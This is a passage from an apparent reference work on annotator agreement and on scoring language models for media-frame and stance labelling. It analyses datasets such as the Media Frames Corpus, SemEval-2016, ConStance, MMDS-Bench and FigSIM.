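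Rare frames can widen the gap further. Arora and colleagues describe alpha as measuring reliability label by label, which suggests an average over the frames. The frame "policy prescription" appears in about 1.5% of the labelled examples, or roughly 9 of 600 photographs. If each annotator used it 9 times and they coincided twice, alpha for that frame would be about 0.21. In an average over 15 frames, this poor value has the same weight as the value for the most common frame. In the Jaccard average, it affects only the 14 photographs on which the annotators differed and lowers the result by 0.023 at most. (These calculations, and the others in this section that no source is named for, were made for this reference.)

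The Jaccard index therefore mostly reflects the common labels.

### Why frames are harder than stance

Labelling an item's frames here takes up to 15 decisions, compared with one for its stance. For each frame, the annotator has to judge how much emphasis is enough to apply the label, and two people with different thresholds will disagree even if they notice the same things.

The *Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020) also states that the frames are not mutually exclusive and that one passage or image may receive several. A story about a lack of money for an anti-smoking programme counts as both "economic" and "capacity and resources". An arrest at the border counts as both "crime" and "security", but its location makes "security" the main frame.

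A photograph often leaves out the fact that would settle such a case. If officers are leading a man past a fence, the picture may not show whether the fence is on a border. Arora and colleagues instructed Pixtral not to label a picture "political" unless it showed a recognisable political figure. Under that rule, a human annotator's label would depend on whether they recognised the face. If only one of two annotators recognises a junior senator, the other sees someone in a suit, which the same instructions class as "none".

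*A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues, 2026) presents 246,229 articles on the Russo-Ukrainian war and allows a rough comparison of annotator agreement on stance and on frames. Two annotators agreed on 86% of 150 stance items, with a kappa of 0.77. For nine frames in 200 articles, two annotators agreed on 85.7% of decisions, but in 65.8% of all decisions they agreed that the frame was absent. Pooling the nine frames and correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.64, and the pooling probably inflates this figure.

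Evidence that images are harder to label than text is weaker. Arora and colleagues argue that pictures provide less context and demand more cultural knowledge, which is plausible. However, they also report alpha values of 0.25 to 0.6 for the leading text corpus with these frames, so the photographs' 0.393 falls within the range for text. The annotators also differed, since two of the study's authors labelled the photographs, while the text corpus relied on undergraduates with high turnover.

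### The Media Frames Corpus

For *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015), 19 undergraduates marked frames in US newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. They highlighted the passages that suggested each frame and chose one primary frame for each article.

The annotators worked in three stages of 14 to 20 weekly rounds, and their training became more intensive over time. In stage 1, they heard little about how well they agreed. In stage 2, they learned their agreement levels at weekly meetings, where they also discussed the pairs of frames they often confused. In stage 3, they received agreement figures for each frame, and pairs who had chosen different primary frames met to try to reach a consensus.

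| Stage and issue | Articles | Annotators per article | Alpha for marked passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, immigration | 4,113 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| 1, smoking | 4,077 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 2, same-sex marriage | 6,298 | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| 3, immigration | 5,549 | 2.2 | 0.20 |

The alphas for passages are a strict measure because they fall when annotators start or end a highlight in different places, which the guidelines barely covered. Agreement on the primary frame was much higher but followed a similar pattern. Same-sex marriage was the hardest issue, even though its annotators received more feedback than those in stage 1.

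For immigration, agreement on the primary frame was significantly higher in stage 3 than on the same articles in stage 1. Only one annotator had worked in both stages, so the improvement didn't come only from the same people getting used to the task. Card and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment. The guidelines were also more developed by stage 3, so the feedback can't explain all of the improvement.

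Discussion appeared to help more. In a test on three batches of 100 immigration articles, a second pair of annotators reconsidered the articles on which the first pair had disagreed, and the two pairs' final primary frames had an average alpha of 0.78. But the second pair saw the first pair's choices, and where the first two annotators had agreed from the start, Card and colleagues used that answer for both pairs, so those articles automatically counted as agreement. The 0.78 shows that two pairs often settle a dispute the same way, although two new pairs starting from unlabelled articles would probably agree less.

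The students also had different thresholds for marking a frame. The annotator who marked the fewest averaged 2.0 frames per article, and the one who marked the most averaged 3.7. If these two had labelled the same articles, and the second had chosen every frame the first chose, their Jaccard index would still have been only about 2.0/3.7, or 0.54.

### Union, intersection and majority

Card and colleagues reproduce a *Denver Post* editorial that two annotators labelled differently. Both marked "economic" and "cultural identity", but the first also marked "policy prescription", while the second also marked "public opinion" and "capacity and resources". Researchers have to decide how to handle such differences.

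The union of their labels has five frames and the intersection has two. A majority rule needs a third annotator. If a third person had marked "economic" and "policy prescription", three frames would have at least two votes: "economic", "cultural identity" and "policy prescription".

The table shows the scores of four invented answers against each gold set. Precision is the share of the system's labels that are in the gold set, and recall is the share of the gold set that the system found.

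| System's answer | Union: precision, recall | Intersection: precision, recall | Majority: precision, recall | At least one label in the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 1.00, 0.20 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.33 | Yes |
| Economic, cultural identity, policy prescription | 1.00, 0.60 | 0.67, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | Yes |
| Economic, crime, health, security | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.33 | Yes |
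| Ten frames, including all five in the union | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.20, 1.00 | 0.30, 1.00 | Yes |

The second answer exactly matches the first human annotator's choices. It loses points under the union rule for omitting labels and under the intersection rule for including extra ones. A larger gold set can never lower a system's precision, but it usually makes full recall harder to reach. This trade-off is reasonable if researchers report both precision and recall.

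For the photographs, Arora and colleagues reported only the last column. They wrote that the union of the annotators' labels required the model to produce all of them, but their score counted a photograph as a success if the model produced just one. Pixtral succeeded on 84.2% of the photographs by this measure. Using the union gave the model more ways to succeed, and the score didn't penalise it for the labels it missed.

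### How much overlap chance would produce

For text, the researchers tested Mistral on a later version of the Media Frames Corpus with more than 32,000 articles. They pooled the annotators' labels for each article and kept the three most frequent. At least one of Mistral's frames was among those three in 95.7% of the articles.

Much of that would happen by luck. If a system picks four of the 15 frames at random and three are correct, the probability of at least one hit is

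$$1 - \frac{\binom{12}{4}}{\binom{15}{4}} = 1 - \frac{495}{1365} \approx 0.64$$

With five random picks, it is 0.74. A system that gave every article the same four common frames would do better still, because some frames are much more frequent than others.

Mistral's precision was 0.42 and its recall 0.62, for an F1 of 0.50. More than half the frames it assigned were not in the gold set, and it missed over a third of those that were. If the gold sets had three frames each, these figures imply that it assigned between four and five per article. Keeping only three gold frames slightly understates its precision, because it discards some frames that a person had chosen. Arora and colleagues calculated that random guessing with three frames per article gives an F1 of 0.18. Mistral clearly identified frames better than chance, and comparing 0.50 with 0.18 is much better evidence of that than the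 95.7%.

The lower figure for photographs, 84.2%, is more impressive. Pixtral gave an average of only 1.3 frames per picture across the news dataset, and two random labels would match at least one label in a gold set of two about 26% of the time. If the average of 1.3 also holds for the 600 photographs, at least 65% of Pixtral's labels must have been in the union of the annotators' labels, because every success needs at least one correct label. However, some successes may be pictures that both the model and an annotator labelled "none", and those provide little evidence of whether it can recognise frames.

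It would be more useful to compare Pixtral's score with a human's than with chance. The two annotators can't provide the human score, because the union is made up of their own labels and each would score 100%. A third person could have provided it by labelling the same photographs. Pixtral would have been about as good as a human by this measure if that person had scored 85%, but well short if they had scored 97%.

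### Is low agreement normal for frames?

Arora and colleagues defend their alpha as in line with earlier work on framing, and other studies partly support this. In *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023), four annotators answered 13 yes-or-no questions about frames in news articles and reached an alpha of 0.52, although pairs of them gave the same answer 78% of the time. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) reports average alphas of 0.49 for English and 0.59 for German, even with weekly calibration sessions. The alpha for the photographs is lower than all three, but not by enough to suggest that the labelling was done badly.

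Card and colleagues argue on principle for keeping both annotators' labels. They accept that some variation comes from mistakes, which researchers should minimise, but attribute much of it to valid differences in interpretation, which they want to preserve. One of the smoking articles, about banning smoking in bars, fits this view. Mistral labelled it "health", "legality" and "fairness", while the gold labels were "policy", "economic" and "quality of life". Mistral's answer scored zero, although few readers would call "health" a wrong frame for a smoking ban.

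The union also has a practical advantage over the intersection, which would have left a photograph without any gold label if the two annotators had no label in common. With a mean Jaccard index of 0.614, this could have happened for up to 39% of the photographs.

Low agreement is common, but it may be avoidable. For *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), two of the authors labelled 100 news articles for seven frames, with an initial average kappa of 0.57. They discussed their disagreements, independently relabelled the disputed articles, and reached 0.84. Some of that gain may have come from one person giving in to the other, but it suggests that a good part of the original disagreement came from slips or unclear definitions. If they had taken the union of their labels after the first round, all those slips would have become gold labels.

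The main weakness of using the union of the two annotators' labels for the photographs is that it treats a careful second reading and a wrong click alike, so a model that repeats the wrong click gets credit. If the annotators had discussed the disputed photographs and been free to keep disagreeing, they would have removed many of the mistakes and kept the real differences. The researchers could then have published precision and recall against each annotator separately, preserving both readings.

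No scoring rule can settle whether the labels are valid measures of framing. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025) cites the criticism that broad categories such as "economic" may not separate how an article frames an issue from what the article is about. The same problem affects the photographs. The original definition of "cultural identity" covers the customs and values of a social group in relation to a policy issue, but Pixtral's instructions also listed concerts, sports and celebrities. When Arora and colleagues compared articles whose picture had this frame with articles whose text had it, the phrase most typical of the picture group was "taylor swift". For such pictures, the label seems to record the subject more than a frame.

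### What 600 photographs can certify about 500,000

A sample of 600 is large enough to estimate one overall rate. If it were a simple random sample, the 95% interval for the 84.2% would run from about 81% to 87%. The interval would be practically the same for a corpus of five million articles, because precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus.

The sample is less informative about individual frames and groups of articles, which are the study's main subject. Arora and colleagues compare frames across 19 topics and outlets with five political leanings. If the 600 photographs were spread evenly, each combination of topic and leaning would have about six. The annotators' labels include only about a dozen photographs with an economic frame, too few to show much about how well Pixtral recognises one.

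Mistral's errors also don't cancel out over many articles. On the Media Frames Corpus, its precision for "fairness" was 0.17 and its recall 0.74, so it assigned this frame more than four times as often as it appears in the gold labels. For "political", precision was 0.68 and recall 0.53, so it assigned that frame about a fifth too rarely. A chart of frame frequencies in half a million articles would reproduce these distortions almost exactly, and its narrow error bars would be misleading.

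The comparison of text and pictures has a similar problem, because different models with different instructions labelled them. The researchers found economic and policy frames much more often in texts. Pixtral was instructed not to infer either frame from formal clothes alone, which could explain part of the difference. But the two annotators also found these frames in fewer than 2% of the examples in the human sample, so the conclusion that they are more common in texts looks safe. The smaller differences between outlets have no such support.

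The main analysis also covered a different population from the one checked. It left out sports and media articles and any article for which a model had answered "None", which reduced the set to 154,000. Excluding the "None" answers removed the errors where Pixtral missed a frame that the annotators saw, but kept those where it assigned a frame and they saw none. Photographs that the annotators had labelled "none" made up 40.9% of the failures, or nearly 40 of the 600 photographs checked. The success rate in the analysed set could therefore be higher or lower than 84.2%.

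### The war news corpus

Mohanty and colleagues checked their machine labels more directly, by comparing the model's labels with each annotator's. Their corpus covers 11 outlets in Russia, Ukraine, the US, the UK and China from February 2022 to August 2024. Phi-4, a Microsoft language model from 2024, labelled frames for the whole period and stance ("favor", "against" or "none") for selected parts of it.

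| Pair | Raw agreement on 150 items | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 86.0% | 0.77 |
| First annotator and Phi-4 | 72.7% | 0.62 |
| Second annotator and Phi-4 | 70.0% | 0.58 |

Mohanty and colleagues call the gap expected for such a nuanced task and consider the labels good enough for studying trends. But subjectivity explains only part of the gap. The annotators agreed on 129 items and disagreed on 21. Phi-4's labels differed from the first annotator's on 41 items and from the second's on 45. Phi-4 must therefore have contradicted both annotators on between 22 and 32 of the items that were clear enough for them to agree on, or 17% to 25%. The lower figure assumes that it matched neither annotator on any of the 21 disputed items.

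Comparing a model with each annotator makes this calculation possible. It would not be possible if the model were scored against the union of the annotators' labels, with one shared label counting as a match, because that score doesn't show how the model performs where the annotators agree.

For frames, Mohanty and colleagues replaced kappa with a coefficient called PABAK because they considered kappa too low for rare labels. For yes-or-no labels, PABAK is the same as Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, so it can also be high for a rare label when annotators seldom agree on where it applies. The average PABAK between the annotators was 0.71. "Public opinion" had the highest PABAK, 0.87, but its kappa would be 0.31 if each annotator had used it in only 5% of the articles.

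The two least reliable frames were "policy" (0.55) and "politics" (0.48), and the researchers suggest merging them. Phi-4's average confidence for "politics" was nevertheless 0.92, slightly above its average for all frames.

The reliability of trends drawn from the stance labels depends on how the errors are distributed. If Phi-4's labels are biased in the same direction in every outlet and period, the bias largely cancels out in comparisons. It would not cancel out if it differed between machine-translated Chinese articles and English ones, or between dispatches from 2022 and those from 2024. The reported shift in Chinese coverage from mildly favourable to mildly unfavourable towards Ukraine is small, and therefore vulnerable to such uneven bias.

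The sample is too small to rule this out. Divided evenly among five countries, 150 items give 30 per country, and an error rate of 28% estimated from 30 items has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Annotators would have to label about 3,100 items to reduce that margin to five points for each country at both the start and the end of the period. At two minutes per item, this would take one person just over 100 hours, and double annotation would take twice as long.

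## Stance labels in tweets and multimodal posts, and why annotators differ on them

Annotators usually agree more often on stance than on frames. When they differ on stance, the question they had to answer has often left something open, such as how much evidence a stance requires. Most research on such gaps has used tweets without pictures, and the best-known dataset dates from 2016. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

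### The SemEval-2016 question

In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) describe labelling more than 4,000 tweets for the 2016 round of SemEval, a recurring competition for systems that analyse language. Each tweet came with one of five targets, such as Hillary Clinton or the statement "Climate Change is a Real Concern".

Crowdworkers saw the target and the text of the tweet, and chose the most likely of four statements: the tweeter supports the target, opposes it, is neutral towards it, or gives no clue. Tweets could express a stance indirectly. For example, a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate suggests that the tweeter opposes Donald Trump. The "neutral" label required evidence of neutrality, and fewer than 1% of the items received it, so the researchers merged it with "no clue" into "neither".

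The researchers deliberately made some of the tweets harder to label by deleting the hashtags they had used to find them, such as #HillNo. This sometimes removed the only mention of the target.

Nearly every tweet had at least eight annotators. The researchers kept a tweet only if at least 60% of its annotators chose the same label, which excluded 28% of the tweets. This raised agreement from 73.1% to 81.85%.

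These figures give the share of annotators who chose a tweet's most common label, averaged over all tweets, so they are higher than raw agreement between two annotators. If six of eight people choose "against", the tweet scores 75%, but at most 16 of the 28 pairs (57%) agree. With exactly eight labels per tweet, an average of 81.85% means two randomly chosen annotators agreed between 65% and 74% of the time.

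Even if eight people picked among three labels at random, the measure would average 51%, and 66% on the tweets that happened to pass the 60% rule. The real annotators scored much higher than that, but the rule still raises the figure. On the excluded tweets, the reported percentages imply an average of about 51%, or four people in eight, so the published dataset is easier than the full set of tweets it came from.

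### One post, two stances

Annotators disagree on some posts because the posts support one part of an issue and oppose another. *Stance Labels Fail When They Matter Most* (Bowen Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a tweet that accepts climate change as real but warns that a carbon tax will destroy the economy. The person who wrote it seems to be for the target "Climate Change is a Real Concern" as a statement of fact, but against the usual policy response.

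Zhang scores such tweets from −2 to +2 on four dimensions: whether they accept the science, how severe they consider the consequences, whether they support mandatory measures, and how much priority they give the issue. The carbon-tax tweet gets roughly +2 for the science, +1 for severity and −2 for policy, and it doesn't address priority. Two annotators can agree on all of this and still choose different labels because they weight the scores differently. For example, invented weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give a sum of +0.6, which suggests "favor", while weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give −0.6, which suggests "against". Zhang calls this the projection problem, because annotators have to project several judgements onto one label.

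The broad definition of "convinced" in ClimateMemes invites the same problem.

If the theory is right, annotators should agree on the label when a tweet's dimensions point the same way. When the dimensions conflict, they should agree on the separate scores but not on the label. Zhang tested this in a pilot with 60 SemEval tweets about the climate target. Three graduate students gave each tweet a stance label and scored the four dimensions, or marked a dimension as not addressed. As a proxy for consistent and conflicting tweets, Zhang used 30 "easy" tweets, on which the language model GPT-4o had matched the gold label, and 30 "hard" tweets, on which it had not.

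| Krippendorff's alpha | Easy tweets | Hard tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Stance label | 0.307 | 0.085 |
| Acceptance of the science | 0.041 | 0.288 |
| Severity | 0.246 | 0.405 |
| Policy | 0.256 | 0.572 |
| Priority | −0.213 | 0.069 |
| Average of the four dimensions | 0.082 | 0.334 |

As Zhang predicted, the students hardly agreed on the labels for the hard tweets, but they agreed moderately on what each tweet's author thought of climate policy.

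The evidence is weaker than the reversal suggests. GPT-4o may have missed the gold label because the tweet was sarcastic or the label was wrong, rather than because the tweet's dimensions conflicted. The students' scores could have shown which tweets contained opposing signals, but Zhang grouped the tweets only by GPT-4o's answers. Agreement was also poor (alpha = 0.307) on tweets that should get the same label however annotators weight the dimensions.

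Zhang attributes the low alpha for dimension scores on easy tweets to the extra effort of scoring dimensions that annotators don't need. Another possible explanation is that most easy tweets were firmly on one side, since such lopsided scores would lower alpha even if the students usually agreed. The two kinds of alpha also aren't directly comparable, because the one for dimensions gives partial credit for near misses and ignores cases where an annotator considered the dimension absent.

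With 30 tweets per group, chance could also have contributed to the fall in label alpha from 0.307 to 0.085. If the three stance labels were about equally common, the fall is roughly as large as its 95% margin of error. Zhang presents the pilot, which comes from the first version of the paper, as initial evidence. The carbon-tax example shows that the mechanism exists, but the pilot can't show how much of the disagreement in stance datasets it explains.

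### No stance or a weak one

A more common dispute is whether a post expresses any stance at all. For *Mawqif-XT*, Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label the stance of each of 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars or a three-term school year. All three annotators agreed on 62.95% of the tweets, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.564. A fourth person settled the disputes.

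In 66.12% of the disputed cases, annotators disagreed between "none" and one of the other two labels. "None" makes up only 13% of the gold labels, so if annotators had disagreed at random, it would have been involved in about 37% of disputes. The definitions explain much of the excess. "Favor" includes support that the author only implies, while "none" applies if there is no evidence either way, so two annotators can notice the same hint and disagree about whether it is enough evidence. "None" also covers irrelevant tweets, so annotators can also disagree about whether a tweet is relevant.

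Disputes over "none" account for only some of the disagreement. In about 125 tweets, an eighth of the dataset, annotators disagreed about whether the author was for or against the target. Kappa was 0.479 both for tweets about women driving and for tweets about electric cars, even though "none" was less than half as common among the gold labels for women driving.

Annotators have similar trouble with the middle label in other datasets. In *AraStance* (2021), annotators judged whether an article agreed with a claim. They disagreed mainly about "discuss", which they confused with "agree" or "unrelated". For *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset of replies to rumours, annotators also rated their confidence and had to give a second-choice label when it was low, so users of the dataset can tell a firm "none" from a hesitant one.

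### What annotators see besides the tweet

How much evidence annotators find depends partly on what researchers show them. Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017) tested this in *ConStance* with 562 tweets from the 2016 US election campaign. They showed crowdworkers each tweet in six contexts and asked whether its author supported Clinton or Trump. At least three people judged each tweet in each context.

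The table gives agreement as in SemEval-2016, as the average share of annotators who chose the most common label. The last column shows how well a classifier trained on each set of labels predicted the stances of 318 other users. At least two of the researchers had agreed on a label for each of these users after examining everything they could find about the person.

| Shown with the tweet | Agreement | Classifier's F1 |
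|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Name and profile picture | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Full profile | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Two previous tweets | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Two previous political tweets | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Registered party | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| All labels combined | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Annotators who saw the tweet author's party registration agreed with each other more, partly because they relied on the same clue. But they often inferred a stance from tweets that didn't reveal one. When the researchers checked 90 tweets whose labels differed depending on the context shown, these annotators were often wrong because they had paid too little attention to the text. Annotators who saw only the tweet made the opposite mistake and chose "neutral" for people who did have a preference.

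Joseph and colleagues also stress that the labels differed between contexts. Agreement fell to 0.77 when they combined the labels from all contexts, and the majority labels from the six contexts were identical for only 43% of the tweets. Similar figures could arise even if context had no effect, because small groups inflate this measure of agreement and their majorities are unstable. If 77% of people would choose a tweet's leading label whatever they were shown, and the rest would all choose one other label, groups of three would have an average agreement of 0.82, and six such groups would all reach the same majority on about 42% of tweets. The direction of the errors is better evidence that context matters, as is the statistically significant rise in agreement when annotators were shown party or previous political tweets.

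The researchers then built a statistical model, also called ConStance, that estimates how often each context and each annotator causes one true label to be recorded as another. A classifier trained this way reached an F1 of 0.77, so labels from weak contexts were still useful once the model accounted for their typical errors.

The experiment treats stance as something a person has, whether or not a given tweet shows it. An annotator who correctly sees no preference in a tweet can therefore still be wrong about the tweeter. The SemEval instructions also asked about the tweeter's stance, but only what could be inferred from the tweet. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021) took an intermediate approach, in which annotators judged the user's stance and reserved "very confident" for tweets that state it explicitly.

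Annotators also add their own context. In a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands and a close replication in the US, *Whose truth is it anyway* found that people's ideology and political knowledge affected how they judged political stances.

### Vaccine tweets with images

One way to avoid conflicting dimensions is to ask about a narrower target. *Identification of Multimodal Stance Towards Frames of Communication* (Weinzierl and Harabagiu, 2023) does this for MMVax-Stance, a dataset of tweets with images about COVID-19 vaccines. The targets are 113 specific statements, for example that a vaccine may cause a severe reaction in people with a certain allergy. The paper calls these statements frames of communication, although each one makes a claim rather than just naming an aspect of the issue.

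Software retrieved the 100 tweets that best matched each statement, which gave 11,300 tweet-statement pairs. Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas judged 7,662 of the pairs relevant, with a kappa of 0.82. Three researchers then labelled the stance of each tweet as "accept", "reject" or "no stance", with a kappa of 0.69. Given how often each label occurs, two annotators would have disagreed on about one pair in five.

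The narrower targets therefore did not produce unusually high agreement, though no one labelled the same tweets with a broad target for comparison. Some of the statements still combine several claims. One combines the claim that scientists have worked on coronavirus vaccines for decades with the claim that the COVID-19 vaccine is safe, and a person tweeting about it can accept the first but reject the second.

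The guidelines also told annotators to consider both the image and the text but, if the two conflicted, to choose the stance of the text. This rule is easy to apply to a sincere caption under an unrelated picture, but it works badly for irony, where the image often shows that the author doesn't mean the words. It is also unclear whether a neutral question above a sarcastic picture counts as a conflict.

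The rule complicates Weinzierl and Harabagiu's analysis. They compared the gold labels with the predictions of a model that read only the text. In 498 of the 5,464 relevant training pairs (9%), one was "accept" and the other "reject", and they inferred that the image had reversed the stance. But annotators who followed the rule would have chosen the text's stance in those cases, so many of the 498 must be errors by the text model or cases where annotators ignored the rule. The researchers acknowledge that wrong labels or predictions could lead to wrong inferences about the images.

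### Replies with seven possible labels

Ding, He and colleagues (2026) collected 3,482 pairs for *MMDS-Bench*, each consisting of a post on X and a direct reply, both with images. Four senior PhD students labelled how each reply responds to the post: "agree", "disagree", "elaborates", "query", "neutral", "unrelated" or "NA". "NA" is for replies that have several equally reasonable readings or that nobody can interpret clearly.

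Two annotators independently labelled 600 of the pairs and reached a kappa of 0.74. They mostly disagreed on labels that are close in practice, such as "agree" and "elaborates", or "neutral" and "unrelated". They also confused "disagree" with "NA" when a reply was sarcastic. The guidelines count sarcasm that signals opposition as disagreement, but annotators can apply that rule only if they recognise what the sarcasm is aimed at.

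The overall kappa gives little information about the rare labels. In the full benchmark, 87% of the replies are labeled "agree" or "disagree", while only five are queries and 14 are neutral. Ding and colleagues use macro F1 as their main metric, which weights every label equally, so the four rarest labels determine more than half the score although they cover 3% of the items. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had the best accuracy, 79.93%, but a macro F1 of only 42.22. Its F1 for "query" implies that it labeled three of the five queries correctly. If the annotators had given one of those three a different label, its macro F1 would have been about two points lower.

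The annotators also marked five sources of difficulty, with these kappas:

- non-literal replies, such as sarcasm and memes: 0.72
- images that are hard to interpret or to relate to the text: 0.71
- replies that require complex reasoning about the exchange: 0.66
- original posts without a clear claim, target or tone: 0.64
- replies that fit several stance labels: 0.61

The last category had the lowest agreement. If annotators used it as often in the double-annotated sample as in the whole benchmark, both chose it for only about half the items where at least one did. People disagree about which items are ambiguous and about how to label them.

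In the full benchmark, 383 replies have this mark, but only 47 have the stance label "NA". So at least 336 replies, nearly a tenth of the benchmark, have one definite gold label even though the annotators recorded that several labels fit. The 12 tested models averaged 38% accuracy on the 383 replies and 58% overall. Some of the gap is surely due to the models' poor understanding, since these replies tend to be difficult in other ways. But a model is also marked wrong when it chooses another label that the annotators considered suitable.

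### Do images make annotators disagree more?

The agreement figures alone don't suggest that annotators agree less on the stance of multimodal posts than on that of text-only tweets. Liang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal Stance Detection*, report kappas of 0.69 to 0.75 for five datasets of tweets with images, and they cite 0.67 for a comparable text dataset on company mergers. In *Multimodal Multi-turn Conversation Stance Detection* (2024), the values range from 0.68 to 0.81 depending on the target. All of these are higher than the 0.564 for the text-only tweets in Mawqif-XT.

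The comparison is loose because the annotators, targets and labels all differ. Liang and colleagues employed researchers with over three years' experience of multimodal work, which could outweigh any difficulty the images added. An image can also make a stance clearer, as when a tweet says only "exactly" above a campaign poster. Nearly half the images in Liang and colleagues' datasets conveyed information about the stance.

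Open conflict between image and text is less common. *MM-StanceDet* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 posts from each of the same five datasets. Image and text conflicted in 15% of the posts about the war in Ukraine, the highest share, and in 9% of those about mergers. The Ukraine dataset also has the highest kappa of the five, so frequent conflict doesn't necessarily mean low agreement between annotators.

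A direct comparison within one dataset suggests the opposite, but it concerns hate speech. In *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, Botelho, Vidgen and Hale (2021) had two trained annotators label each of 5,000 tweets with images. The annotators agreed less on tweets where they needed both text and image than on those where the text was enough. Botelho and colleagues conclude that the richer context helps annotators, but that is hard to reconcile with the lower agreement. A more natural reading is that combining text and image requires an extra inference, which people make differently. But the annotators themselves decided which tweets needed both, so the two groups of tweets may also differ in how subtle the hate was.

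A better test would follow the design of ConStance and show the same posts to different annotators as text only, image only and both together. If agreement fell when the image was added, and fell most on ironic posts, the image would be the likely cause of the drop. None of these stance studies reports such a test.

### What better guidelines could change

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes resolvable disagreement, which researchers can reduce by improving the task, from irreducible disagreement, which reflects who the annotators are. Higher agreement after a guideline change does not prove that the disagreement was resolvable, because almost any rule makes annotators more consistent if they follow it.

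Guidelines can prevent disagreements caused by annotators answering different questions. They can specify whether the label describes the post or its author, and what other information annotators should use. They can also separate irrelevant posts from relevant ones without a stance, and add a label for mixed views. Worked examples can help annotators set more similar thresholds for what counts as a weak stance, though some posts will always fall near the border.

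For the carbon-tax tweet, a rule that policy outweighs science would lead annotators to agree on "against", but only by imposing one reading on all of them, and the label would no longer show that the tweet's author accepts the science. Separate questions about science and policy would preserve both answers, but they would take more work, and annotators might still disagree on either one. If a benchmark needs a single label, also collecting a second choice, as SCRum-9 does, would at least record the alternative.

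Sarcasm is harder to deal with, because no definition can give annotators the background knowledge they need to recognise a joke. Researchers can show annotators more of the conversation or choose people who know the community. The instruction to follow the text when an image contradicts it will lead annotators to give the same label whether or not they get the joke, but a system that understands the irony will be marked wrong.

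## Expert and lay annotators on the same memes and texts

A meme about suicide can be dark humour, or it can be a sign that its author is in danger. A psychologist may be better at noticing the danger, while someone who spends more time on Reddit may be better at getting the joke. Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026), in *FigSIM*, had one annotator from psychology and one from computing label the same 900 memes. (Where this section gives a calculation without naming a source, it is this reference's own.)

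### A psychologist and a computing researcher

Chen and colleagues drew 1,050 memes at random from the Reddit community r/SuicideMeme and later discarded one. They adapted their six severity labels from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to assess suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The annotators also marked figurative language (metaphor, pun, irony or sarcasm) and suicide-related content, such as factors that might protect or harm someone. Two further labels record whether a reader needs the text, the image or both to understand the meme ("modality"), and whether the reader needs background knowledge ("context").

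A registered psychologist who researches youth suicide prevention and three researchers in computing and health informatics tested the scheme. They independently labelled two pilot batches of 50 memes, met to resolve their disagreements and revised the definitions. They then measured their agreement on a calibration batch of another 50 memes. The psychologist and one of the computing researchers independently labelled the remaining 900 memes, and a third member of the group chose the final label where they differed. The published agreement figures cover only these 900 memes, which is the right choice because the annotators had already discussed the pilot memes.

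| Category | Cohen's kappa | Uncorrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | 0.88 | 98% |
| Severity | 0.65 | 72% |
| Suicide-related content | 0.63 (average over labels) | Jaccard index 0.75 |
| Context | 0.58 | 92% |
| Figurative language | 0.56 (average over labels) | Jaccard index 0.78 |

By kappa, the two annotators agreed least on figurative language and context. Irony or sarcasm had the lowest kappa of the figurative labels, 0.52, although four-fifths of the memes have this label. If both annotators used it about that often, they disagreed on it for roughly 140 memes. They agreed on context for 92% of the memes, but this figure and the kappa together imply that each annotator marked about 95 memes as requiring background knowledge and that they agreed on only 60 of them.

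Annotators disagreed about severity on about 250 of the 900 memes, more than for any other label. Severity's kappa is higher because two people choosing among six levels rarely agree by chance. Many of the disagreements may be near misses, such as "wish to be dead" versus "suicide ideation", but unweighted kappa counts these the same as "none" versus "suicide death". A version of alpha for ordered labels would treat near misses as smaller disagreements.

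Chen and colleagues suggest that the subjectivity of figurative language and differences in the annotators' backgrounds may explain the lower values. With one person from each field, nobody can separate the effect of profession from personal habit. If the study had used two psychologists and two computing researchers, it could have compared agreement within each field with agreement between them. Knowing which of the two annotators gave the higher severity labels would also help.

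The lack of a second psychologist weakened the adjudication. The group's only psychologist was already one of the pair, so the person who settled the disputes came from computing or health informatics. For severity, the label with the strongest clinical basis, a lay annotator had the final say on more than a quarter of the memes.

Clinical training may also help less here than the scale's origin suggests. The annotators couldn't question a meme's author as a clinician can question a patient, so they assumed that a meme indirectly expresses its author's own state unless it indicates otherwise. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the labels as clinical judgements. Gemini 3 Pro, the 2025 model with the best severity results, tended to underestimate the higher levels, especially in figurative memes. Some of these errors are probably failures to recognise danger, but because of the annotators'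 assumption, a model that correctly took an exaggeration as a joke would lose points too.

Two annotators from the same profession did agree more often on similar material. *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* reports a kappa of 0.77 between a medical doctor and a psychiatry professor who sorted posts with harmful suicide content into categories. However, they could see earlier posts and metadata, and they used a different set of categories, so shared training alone can't explain the higher agreement.

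### What discussion did for harmful memes

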